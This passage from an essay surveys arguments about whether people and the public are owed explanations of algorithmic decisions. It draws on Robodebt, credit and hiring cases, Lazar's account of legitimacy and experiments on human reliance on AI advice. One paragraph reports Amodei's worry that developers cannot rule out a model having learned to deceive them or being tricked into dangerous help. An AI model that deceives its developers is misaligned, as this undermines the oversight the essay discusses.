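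Kyle Behm's case might suggest that evidence of unfairness would be enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a number of low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, though nobody had complained about his behaviour at work since then. No employer explained its decision, but his father, a retired lawyer, still had enough evidence to file a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles employment discrimination.

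Vredenburgh asks us to imagine people like Kyle whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would never have complained, because they wouldn't have recognised a low score as possible evidence of discrimination. Likewise, someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness. Unless she knows that, she can't object that it is a poor sign.

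This is a good reply to the suggestion that bare evidence is enough, but it doesn't quite show that explanations are necessary. Other people in Kyle's position lack a lawyer as much as an explanation, and a regulator that checked personality tests for bias could protect them without telling them how the scoring works. Such checks would do less for agency and representation, because Kyle would still not know how to get a job and would have no say in whether employers use personality tests at all.

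### The dilemma

An explanation is useful only if it is true and the person receiving it can understand it. A simple explanation may leave out the factors that mattered, and only experts, or people who can pay them, can use a detailed one. An institution such as a bank could tailor each explanation to the person, but this seems too expensive, because the institution would have to collect a lot of information about that person, document its decisions in detail and pay someone to explain them.

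Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe only a high-level description of their rules (what Creel calls functional transparency) and free access to experts who help people use it. A bank that uses a scorecard can publish its table of points. For a neural network, she relies on techniques that fit a simpler model with explicit rules to the network's outputs, then test whether the two agree on new cases. The bank can keep using the network to make decisions and use the simpler model to explain them.

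Her model for the free expert is the welfare caseworker. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call. Previously, they could phone a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. Caseworkers sometimes also argue on a claimant's behalf. An expert who sees many cases can notice patterns that no individual could, such as employers repeatedly rejecting a group of applicants like Kyle. In Stanford HAI's interview *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she suggested that everyone might have a representative with a duty to look after their data, because people already have little time for everyday chores.

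### A test in Australia

Vredenburgh cites an Australian system for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, now known as Robodebt, as evidence that a general rule can be enough. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights (Vredenburgh's paper gives 24). It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that she had not under-reported her income, or the agency would demand money back.

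Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 in each of the first ten fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 16, truthfully reporting no income. To keep the sums simple, suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$200.

Assumed income: A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 per fortnight

Supposed overpayment: (A$500 − A$200) × 0.5 = A$150 per fortnight

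Debt: A$150 × 16 = A$2,400

She owes nothing. Averaging would have done no harm if she had earned the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for a public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Anyone who knows the method can see what went wrong in this example without reading any code. According to Vredenburgh, campaigns that publicised the method allowed people to correct mistakes in their own cases, and to that extent the example supports her.

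But the scheme continued long after its central flaw was public. By the end of 2016, critics were calling averaging inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme remained in place until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The government gave up averaging only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful.

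Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money. In June 2026 a court approved a settlement under which about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

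Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal. In Australia people could appeal, and some won, but the agency kept applying the same rule to everyone else. Free experts would have needed some way to turn individual wins into a policy change.

An explanation before the scheme began might have done more. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't disclose the averaging or the legal problem with it, although one government department had advised that the averaging was unlawful. If officials had been required to publish the rule and its legal basis before starting, they would have had to admit the problem or lie about it publicly. This is a better argument for representation than for accountability.

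High-level rules can also leave a person's case unsettled. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) concerned a man who received youth allowance while working casually at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015. According to The Lawyer Mag's *High Court clarifies income apportionment rules in youth allowance debt case* (2026), his employer paid him weekly, and his payslips didn't show which days he had worked. This made it hard to match his wages to the fortnights on which his benefit depended. More than a decade after the events, the court ruled against him, holding that officials must count income in the earliest fortnight in which they can be satisfied that he earned, derived or received it. Until then, even a free expert could have given him only an opinion on how the rules applied to his case.

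### When the simple rule is not the real one

With a neural network, the simple rule may not explain the decision about the person who asks. Suppose the bank's simplified model agrees with the real one on 95 of every 100 applications. In the other five cases, the bank would be explaining a rule that doesn't account for its decision, and those cases could well include some of the mistakes the applicant would want to find. Vredenburgh acknowledges the danger that people will think they understand a decision when they don't.

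She responds that the duty depends on the stakes. When they are low, there is no right to an explanation. When they are high, an institution that distributes harms or entitlements may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no opportunity to learn how to satisfy the rules. If it distributes benefits, abstract explanations may be enough, provided they leave everyone equally well placed to compete.

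She also considers the surrounding society. A person needs a less personal explanation if many lenders use different scoring models, and a more personal one if people can't get an education without a loan.

This has awkward results for two of the cases. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law, which requires reasons for every refusal. On that view, the bank could not use the language model unless it could tell applicants how to meet the model's standards. Since nobody can write down the rule the model applies, the bank might have to go back to the scorecard. On her view, a single job application matters less, and an employer may owe a full justification only when there is evidence of discrimination. Kyle Behm, whose case first illustrated the need for explanations, might get very little explanation from any one of the employers who turned him down.

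It is also uncertain how much free experts would cost to provide. Vredenburgh argues that they are affordable because they mostly need to know how an institution works, not the details of every decision, but she gives no estimate. She suggests that an AI system could do the job where benefits are at stake, and people already seem to be using AI in this way. Stanford HAI reported in November 2026 that more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed that year in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. That is evidence of demand for cheap legal help, but it doesn't show whether the help is good. In Arunkumar's tests, language models often gave true reasons that were useless as advice, which suggests that an AI expert would need careful checking.

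### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on informed consent, which would extend it to some people whom Vredenburgh leaves out. A person who lets a company use her data consents on the basis of some explanation of what the company will do with it. With machine learning, however, the company can't fully predict how it will use the data or what its system will infer. Her consent is therefore incomplete, and she needs an assurance that the company will answer for what happens later. Kim and Routledge argue that the company provides this assurance by being ready to explain afterwards.

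They derive two rights from it. A person the company has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation, because she needs to know what should be put right and who is responsible, and because a real apology includes an account of what happened. Their example is the Apple Card, launched in 2019. Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. When the couple complained, a customer service representative blamed the algorithm.

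People have the other right, to an updating explanation, even if they have suffered no harm. Trust should change with the evidence, so people need to know what a company has done with their data to decide whether to keep trusting it. Someone who clicks on pictures of traffic lights to prove that she is human may be helping to train image-recognition systems, and she may not want to help build military drones. On this view, she is entitled to an explanation even though nobody has made a decision about her. Under Vredenburgh's argument, she probably wouldn't be, because little in her own life depends on the answer.

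Josef K., by contrast, never consented to anything. Kim and Routledge concede that the right to an explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or an institution can justifiably do without it. Their argument therefore probably doesn't cover many decisions by police, tax offices and welfare agencies, which are among the clearest cases on Vredenburgh's account.

The argument itself also has a gap. Its second premise is that readiness to explain is "unique" in helping to assure people, but Kim and Routledge later call it a fitting sign of commitment that is "perhaps not exhaustive". An independent inspector or a guaranteed right to withdraw one's data might also reassure people. Explanation would then be one good way to earn trust, which is not enough to establish a right to it.

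### Agency and autonomy

Another argument rests on deliberative agency, the ability to form judgements and act on plans for one's own reasons, which requires knowledge. A patient can't sensibly choose whether to have an operation if her doctor won't say why he recommends it. The same is true if the recommendation came from software. On this view, people have a right to reasons when they lack knowledge that matters to an important part of their lives and someone else is responsible for providing it. Withholding reasons can then resemble lying, because it steers the person instead of letting her decide.

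This argument applies to private life, unlike Vredenburgh's. For example, a man whose partner leaves him without explanation may have a claim to know why, even though a relationship is not hierarchical and should be voluntary. But the argument focuses on decisions that significantly affect the person asking, whereas Vredenburgh's also supports giving people the reasons for a proposed rule so that they can comment before anyone applies it to them.

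In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) also discusses planning, focusing on what people need to know before a decision. He imagines GOV-1, a system that uses a questionnaire to choose candidates for all government jobs. It is fair and trusted, and it chooses better than any human team or rival system. Rejected candidates can have another system reconsider their cases, and the government answers for GOV-1's mistakes. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government career therefore can't tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a year abroad, and she can't weigh that career against the other things she wants from life. Vaassen argues that GOV-1 undermines her autonomy despite its merits.

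Vaassen would not require the government to list every pattern in the system. If a certain kind of social media username raises the chances of a few unusual candidates by 0.02%, the student can ignore it. She needs to know about patterns that hold in most circumstances, such as a near-absolute requirement for a degree.

Vredenburgh might allow GOV-1, because if a job is a benefit and all candidates are equally ignorant of how GOV-1 decides, none of them has an unfair advantage. For Vaassen, their ignorance would be a problem even if they all shared it. But Vaassen's argument requires only that people know the causes of a decision. If the government announced that GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, students could plan accordingly, and their autonomy would be safe even if the preference were silly. Vredenburgh would also require the government to say why debating should count.

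Vaassen admits that an announcement like that has drawbacks. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive universities, publishing this mostly helps people who can afford the fees. Students may also join debating clubs just to improve their applications, without learning to argue, which makes membership a worse guide to ability. Vredenburgh hopes that explaining what actually leads to the outcomes institutions want will limit such gaming, because people will develop the skill and not just the sign of it. That seems optimistic when the sign is much easier to acquire than the skill.

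## Does the public have a claim to understand powerful AI systems?

Vredenburgh, Vaassen, and Kim and Routledge all base a person's claim to an explanation on something of her own, such as her plans or her data. Lazar thinks the claim belongs mainly to the political community, including people the system never assessed. Suppose a welfare agency leaves the decision on a benefit application to a contractor's secret model, and the application is rightly refused. The applicant may have no complaint about the result. Lazar thinks other citizens still have a complaint about how the decision was made, because they are entitled to decide who exercises power over them and how, and they never gave the contractor that power.

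### From power to explanation

The argument starts with power, which Lazar defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. AI lets fewer people have larger effects on more lives. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. The head of Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk scores, could influence them by telling the engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Small effects can also add up. Most people are hardly affected by whether a social media platform promotes one of their posts, but the platform's rule for promoting posts can change a country's political debate.

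He doesn't think power is bad in itself, since it can protect the weak, but it conflicts with three values he calls democratic: individual liberty (protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it), relational equality (a society whose members treat one another as moral equals) and collective self-determination (shaping the terms of a shared life together). Good results don't remove the conflict, so people ruled by a wise and kind dictator still have a reason to overthrow him.

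So power needs procedural legitimacy and proper authority as well as good aims. Procedural legitimacy concerns how people use power. It requires limits on what they may do, public rules that they apply consistently, and ways for others to challenge and replace them. Proper authority concerns whether they are the right people to use it, and for those who govern, it comes from democratic authorisation. To govern, in his sense, is to settle, apply and enforce the rules of an institution. The standards are strictest when much is at stake.

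Both standards require publicity. A reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether the people in power meet them, and she can do that only if those people can explain their decisions.

Lazar imagines a state that pursues good ends, but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it follows proper procedures or has a right to rule. He thinks such a state could have neither legitimacy nor authority. Its officials could still be following every rule unseen, but his best reply to this objection is that legitimacy includes accountability, and citizens can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell when officials break them. He also argues that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not equals. This is less convincing, because a nurse may give two patients equal care even if neither can see how she treats the other.

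Another of Lazar's examples concerns authority. A town has a computer pick 100 residents at random as special litter constables. The computer notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but this one can't prove her appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed. The example is persuasive, but a public list of names would provide the missing proof, and you wouldn't need to know how the computer chose.

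### What the public would need to know

That fits the kind of explanation Lazar has in mind. The powerful don't have to explain every decision. They have to be able to explain when called on, and it is often enough to explain the decision system as a whole. A citizen would need to find out:

- which rules the system applies, and whether anyone altered them to suit the software
- what data it uses and what data the developer trained it on
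- whether it treats like cases alike, for instance if only the person's race changes
- whether a trivial change in the data, or an engineer's arbitrary choice between two equally good models, would have reversed the result
- which people made which choices, and who authorised them to do so.

Online copyright shows why the last item matters. Governments typically exempt platforms from liability for pirated material if the platforms promptly block it. Platforms want to keep costs and legal risks low, so their filters predictably block more than the law requires. Lazar describes this as rewriting copyright law without authorisation, and the public can discover it only if someone explains how the filters work.

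Much of this information is about people and procedures, so an agency could provide it even for a language model. Lazar concludes that publicity does not depend on technical explanations of how inscrutable models work. But he also wants to know whether a system decides for the right reasons, which is hard to establish from outside. He compares someone who follows a horoscope and happens to do well with someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The horoscope reader is less self-determining, and so is a community whose officials rely on models that not even scientists understand. Technical understanding would therefore make the community more self-determining.

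### Exceptions and objections

Some power needs little or no public explanation. A woman has power over a man whose love she does not return, but whom she loves is a private matter. The standards are also looser when the stakes are low. Lazar can also tolerate opaque medical tools when trials show that they work, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same outcome.

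Secrecy may also be necessary. Businesses that knew exactly how a search engine ranks pages could game the ranking. An army can't explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy. Lazar replies that the army owes the explanation to the people it defends, and can give it to their elected representatives in a secure setting.

A different objection is that a good justification is enough. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that it matters more for an algorithm to be justifiable than transparent, even for people who want to challenge a decision. Lazar answers that a justification shows only that the decision was a good one, not how the powerful reached it or whether they had the right to make it. This reply works against someone who justifies only the outcome, but it has less force against someone who also justifies the procedure and the choice of decision-maker, since that would include much of what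 Lazar wants explained.

Lazar doubts that companies can justify their power by saying that users consented to it when they accepted the terms of service, because giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to be a reasonable alternative. People who share their data also reveal things about others who never consented. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid.

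### Reasons that everyone could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason gives a different test of what the powerful must explain. Because reasonable people disagree about religion and morality, the basic rules they impose on one another need reasons that all of them could accept. The same idea might help when a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan. The bank points to the model's record of correct predictions, and the applicant objects that a correlation is no reason to refuse her. Accountability would be a formality if the bank's standards always prevailed, but if the applicant's always did, she could reject even the best-run system. Public reason requires the bank to appeal to common ground, such as equal treatment and widely accepted scientific methods. A bank that relied on divine guidance would fail this test even if its borrowers always repaid. Lazar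 asks less of the reasons themselves and thinks it probably matters more that they are on the public record, where people can object to them.

Stone and Mittelstadt think this overstretches public reason, which Rawls meant for constitutional fundamentals. The designers of a risk score for courts have to decide how many harmless people a judge may detain to stop one dangerous person. Reasonable people will disagree about the number, and they can't settle it by appealing to principles they share. Stone and Mittelstadt prefer democratic authorisation, which aims to give everyone equal influence over a decision even when they can't agree on the reasons for it. They accept that public reason may work for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, which could come to include frontier models.

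Courts and public agencies may face a stricter publicity requirement. In the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, the state must treat people as equals, and people must be able to see that it does. Officials would then have to give reasons that connect the law to the facts of each case, and make those reasons available. For example, a police officer may fine a driver because she was measured speeding, but not because she drives a sports car and sports-car drivers often speed.

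A learned model does something closer to fining the sports car, because it puts a person in a category based on her resemblance to other people in it. Its decision could therefore fail the test even if the agency published every weight. The loan scorecard has the same defect, although anyone can read it. So the objection is partly to judging people by statistics, and better explanations won't fix that. One solution is for the agency to state publicly its reasons for using a model that can't produce reasons for its decisions, and to have appeals heard by people who can explain theirs. This is close to Lazar's conclusion that the institution must be explainable even if the inside of the model is not, but it does little for people who never appeal.

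### Popular, accurate and still unauthorised

Stone and Mittelstadt find that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with accuracy, fairness or expertise. Public acceptance doesn't make a system legitimate, since Enron and Volkswagen both had good reputations until their misconduct came out, and people are slow to question an institution that has become part of daily life. Accuracy, fairness and expertise don't make it legitimate either, just as being much better with money than your friend doesn't entitle you to manage hers.

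An explanation that reassures the public doesn't make an AI system legitimate. Even a complete and true explanation only lets people find out whether a company has the right to its power, and they may find that it doesn't.

In many cases, legislatures have already authorised the power that an AI system is used to exercise. They allow insurers to set premiums and lenders to refuse loans, within limits. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a new justification is needed when automation gives power to someone new, as COMPAS did with its developer, Northpointe, or changes what an existing power-holder can do. So a bank's right to turn down a loan applicant may not be in doubt, but it is less clear what entitles the developer of the bank's language model to influence refusals at every bank that uses the same model.

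### Frontier models

A frontier model can give its developer influence over many institutions at once. The British government has tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT that answers questions about public services. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that this gives OpenAI power, perhaps illegitimate, over how people deal with their government.

Lazar (2024) goes further in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, arguing that language models govern the people who use them. His main example is Anthropic's Claude. During training, one copy of the model writes pairs of answers to requests, and another chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a list of principles Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic then trains the model towards the preferred answers. The first constitution drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its principles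 overlapped and had no order of priority, so the model did much of the interpreting. When Claude refuses a request, it is enforcing a rule that Anthropic chose in outline and the model filled in.

Developers call this kind of training "alignment", meaning that it fits the model to human values. Lazar objects that alignment at best ensures that power serves good ends, and leaves open whether the developer uses fair procedures or has a right to govern anyone. He makes a similar point about Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content. The Board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures careful, but it exists only because the company decided to create it.

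Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes a broader moral claim in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Because such systems would be central to the economy, technology and national security, and would act with great autonomy, he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He concludes that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform people's lives.

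Most of Amodei's reasons are practical. Developers who can't see inside a model can't rule out that it has learned to deceive them, and they can't find every way to trick it into giving dangerous help. He offers almost no argument that people *deserve* to understand. Lazar's work could supply one, but it would support a claim to a different kind of knowledge. Amodei wants researchers to know how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour, but even if they succeeded completely, the public wouldn't know who had authorised Anthropic to choose Claude's rules. His standard is also low in one respect, since humanity is no longer "totally ignorant" once a few researchers understand part of a model.

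The two claims overlap when a model acts with little supervision. The public can ask an official which rule she applied and check her records. But when a model interprets vague principles by itself, people can't tell from the written principles alone which rule it followed, and they may have to test the model or look inside it. The more decisions institutions leave to such models, the stronger the case that publicity requires technical explanations.

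### Who must understand?

Lazar argues that whoever exercises the power owes the explanation. An agency would have to explain why it uses a model and under what rules, and the developer would have to account for its training choices. Amodei proposes much lighter obligations. He urges companies to spend more on interpretability and wants governments to make them disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He doesn't want the law to require such tests yet, because the methods are too immature. He also hopes that interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, so he has a stake in how much is required.

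It is also unclear which public should receive the explanation. In March 2025 the American government announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those it identified. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* notes that the press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half, while the government explained neither the evidence nor how it used the AI. Under Lazar's argument, the students have a claim because the policy restricts their freedom, even though they can't vote in American elections, but the main claim belongs to the American public, in whose name the government acts. A chatbot with users in most countries has no single public of this kind. Amodei's "humanity" includes everyone, but no representative body exists for all of humanity that a developer could report to.

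Perhaps trusted experts could understand these systems on everyone else's behalf. De Laat (2018) concludes in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* that, for now, full transparency is feasible only for oversight bodies, and that extending it to the public is normally inadvisable. Stone and Mittelstadt would also leave technical decisions to experts, within limits set by legislatures and regulators. Parliament, for example, authorises insurance companies without calculating individual premiums.

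Pamuk argues that the public itself needs a justification of the whole system, in terms people can understand and by standards decided through politics. Technical disclosure would mostly give more power to the experts who can read it. For the visa policy, a list of phrases the software looks for would be less useful than an account of what counts as support for terrorism, who decided that, and who is harmed by mistakes.

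These positions are compatible if experts and the public answer different questions. Most people could reasonably take an independent expert's word on whether a model relies on a student's nationality, which is a factual matter. But how many innocent students may lose their visas is a political choice, and technical knowledge does not entitle experts to make it alone.

Even on factual matters, experts need independence and full access. Some of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, so their interests may differ from the public's. An outside body may have to rely on what others tell it, as Australia's Ombudsman did when a senior official misled its investigation of Robodebt.

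## Are explanations needed if a system is accurate and fair?

Suppose an independent expert tests the bank's language model and reports that it predicts defaults better than the loan officers, and equally well for every ethnic group. Several philosophers would say that the refused applicant has no further claim to an explanation. Others think a right to explanation requires something machines can't provide, or that its burdens outweigh its benefits.

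### Trusting the track record

The best examples for the first view come from medicine. Doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone knew why they worked. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that where people know so little about causes, it is wrong to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because the less accurate system would lead to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

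Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by a reliable system, even if nobody can follow how the system arrived at it. They call this position computational reliabilism. It requires more than good test results, since Durán also counts formal methods, expert competence and the research culture as indicators of reliability. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would not qualify as reliable, however well it did in tests, because expert knowledge does not support the idea that faces reveal criminality.

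In 2020, Maya Krishnan argued that other methods can achieve what explanations are supposed to achieve. A loan officer who needs to justify relying on a model can cite its reliability. A regulator worried about discrimination can compare outcomes across groups, and the developer can correct a bias without knowing how the model works inside.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) rejects this conclusion but traces it to Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On Buijsman's reading, a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified because the court followed that procedure.

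Huang and Grote (2026) set out the statistical reasoning in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. The developer holds back some past cases, has the model predict them and counts its errors. If there are enough of these cases and future cases resemble them, the error rate is a good estimate of how often the model will be wrong in use, regardless of how the model works.

But those conditions often fail. A model tested on borrowers during a boom may do badly in a recession. Lending decisions are also harder to check than many medical ones. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) separates outputs that someone can verify independently from those that nobody can. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis of cancer, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank's accuracy figure is therefore least informative about the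 applicants it refused, who are the most likely to want an explanation.

A model can also be accurate about the wrong thing. Huang and Grote give the example of predicting health costs as a stand-in for health needs, which costs may not adequately capture. When British schools cancelled final examinations in 2020, an automated calculation took each school's expected performance into account and gave lower grades to students at weak schools. A regulator could find such faults by asking what the developers had chosen to predict, without looking inside the model. These faults are therefore a reason to demand information about the system, but not yet a reason to explain each decision.

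The case of the applicant whose income was mistyped is different. Even if the model is right 95 times in 100, she wants to know whether her case is one of the other five, and she can't learn that from the model's overall accuracy.

London's argument also assumes that explainable systems are less accurate. Buijsman cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear link between explainability and lower accuracy. Where a simple model does as well as an opaque one, patients and borrowers lose nothing if the simple one is used.

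### Accurate models, less accurate decisions

Buijsman's main reply is that, even if only outcomes matter, a model's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decision when a person makes that decision, as EU law often requires. That person may ignore good advice from the model (under-reliance) or follow bad advice (over-reliance).

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure whether people rely on AI appropriately by asking them to make a decision, showing them the system's advice and letting them revise. Only cases where the person's first decision differs from the advice are informative. In those cases, the researchers look at how often people who were wrong accept correct advice, and how often people who were right reject incorrect advice.

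The 200 participants in the Schemmer experiment had to spot fake hotel reviews. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that people get at most 62% right unaided, while a simple model gets about 87%. According to Buijsman, participants in the experiment were right 55.5% of the time without AI assistance and 53.9% of the time with a system that was 86% accurate, even though they earned extra money for correct answers. He attributes this to participants keeping their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system.

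These figures are hard to reconcile. If participants switched to the system's answer in 28% of disagreements, regardless of which side was right, their accuracy should have risen:

Expected gain: 0.28 × (86 − 55.5) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

Expected accuracy: 55.5 + 8.5 = 64%

To fall to 53.9% instead, they would have had to accept about 93% of the system's wrong corrections and only 15% of its right ones (assuming its mistakes were unrelated to theirs), which is hard to believe. Schemmer and colleagues designed the experiment to test how explanations affect reliance, so the two percentages may describe different groups of people rather than the same people before and after advice. The 72% figure is still enough for Buijsman's purpose, because people who reject most of an 86% accurate system's advice will make decisions that are much less than 86% accurate.

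Dell'Acqua describes the opposite problem in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, purely on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each assessment had a right answer. Recruiters were randomly given a perfect system, one that was 85% accurate, one that was 75% accurate or no system, and they knew which. Those with the 85% system spent less time on the applications and assessed them less accurately than those with the 75% system.

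Dell'Acqua explains this with a small model of effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and checking an application carefully guarantees a correct decision but takes effort worth 0.2. Checking then leaves her with 0.8, so she checks only if she is less than 80% sure of the system's advice. If the system is right 75% of the time, she always checks and makes no mistakes, but if it is right 85% of the time, she never checks and makes mistakes in 15% of cases.

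Real recruiters can't guarantee a right answer by trying harder, as Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, shows by working out the accuracy of each group from the paper's regression results:

| Recruiters' assistance | Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy of the recruiters' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker system | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger system | 85% | 74.4% |

The gap between the two assisted groups is one percentage point. It is larger on a measure that accounts for the recruiters' confidence, but only just statistically significant. The instructions also described the stronger system more positively, so their wording might have caused part of the effect. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear in a repeat of the experiment.

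The table supports Buijsman's claim that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. But the stronger system would have done about ten points better without the recruiters. That suggests removing them, which he would not welcome. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, outcomes give no reason to prefer a less accurate but explainable process. His solution is to give people and opaque systems different tasks, so that a person can explain the final decision.

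Accurate systems can also be useful without explanations. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a good AI adviser improved people's judgements whether or not they knew how accurate it was. A poor adviser made their judgements worse than when they worked alone, until the experimenters disclosed its true accuracy. This supports London and Krishnan, because the disclosure removed the harm without explaining how the system worked.

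However, people do not always respond much to accuracy figures. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people either. In 2023, researchers gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Mollick reports that 84% of those working without the model solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those using it. Newer models may well solve that problem, but consultants could make the same mistake on tasks those models handle badly. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people both neglect useful systems and rely on deficient ones.

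### Do explanations help the person who decides?

Buijsman's argument supports explanations only if they improve reliance, and the usual kinds mostly don't. He cites four studies in which people saw either scores showing how much each input factor counted or statements of what would have changed the output. Their decisions improved little or not at all. Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier experiments that used such scores for individual cases. The scores improved reliance in two, worsened it in two and made no difference in one.

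Buijsman replies that people in such studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, as they should have been if they had understood it. He concludes that these explanations failed to produce understanding, so the studies can't show whether understanding helps. This is reasonable, but it makes his case depend on a prediction about what better explanations would do. It also gives critics a new argument, that a right to explanations is worth little if the explanations don't help people understand.

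Some evidence supports the prediction. Buijsman cites two studies in which over-reliance fell when researchers tailored explanations to the task so that people could check the system more easily. In a third study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations relied on it more, and kept doing so after its accuracy dropped.

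Other experiments are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they didn't help people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which language models' explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when the model cited sources or when its wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies.

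Perhaps it helps to give people something they can check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to say they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to say they relied on it less. The correlation with explanations was small, and people who already trusted the system may have been more willing to read them. For the loan officer, this would mean putting the relevant bank statement next to the model's reasons.

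People who use AI to make decisions might prefer not to see explanations. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) summarises an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's risk predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. According to Harvard D3, they avoided explanations that might force them to confront discrimination they stood to profit from. When the researchers replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the effect of the profit incentive almost vanished.

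A follow-up experiment removed the moral conflict. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said what they would pay for an explanation. They undervalued it because they didn't foresee how it would combine with what they already knew. For example, if a loan officer knows from the applicant's letter that the gap was for childcare, she can tell when to overrule the model once she learns that it penalised the gap.

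Buijsman also argues that explanations help institutions correct mistakes later. Someone who thinks the bank used false data needs to see the data, but someone who objects only to the reasoning needs to know what it was. Developers can diagnose some mistakes without looking inside the system. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway, the cause was obvious, but subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that hoping for precise repairs may be partly wishful, because developers often can't do much more than retrain the model on different data.

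### Is the right superfluous, impossible or badly aimed?

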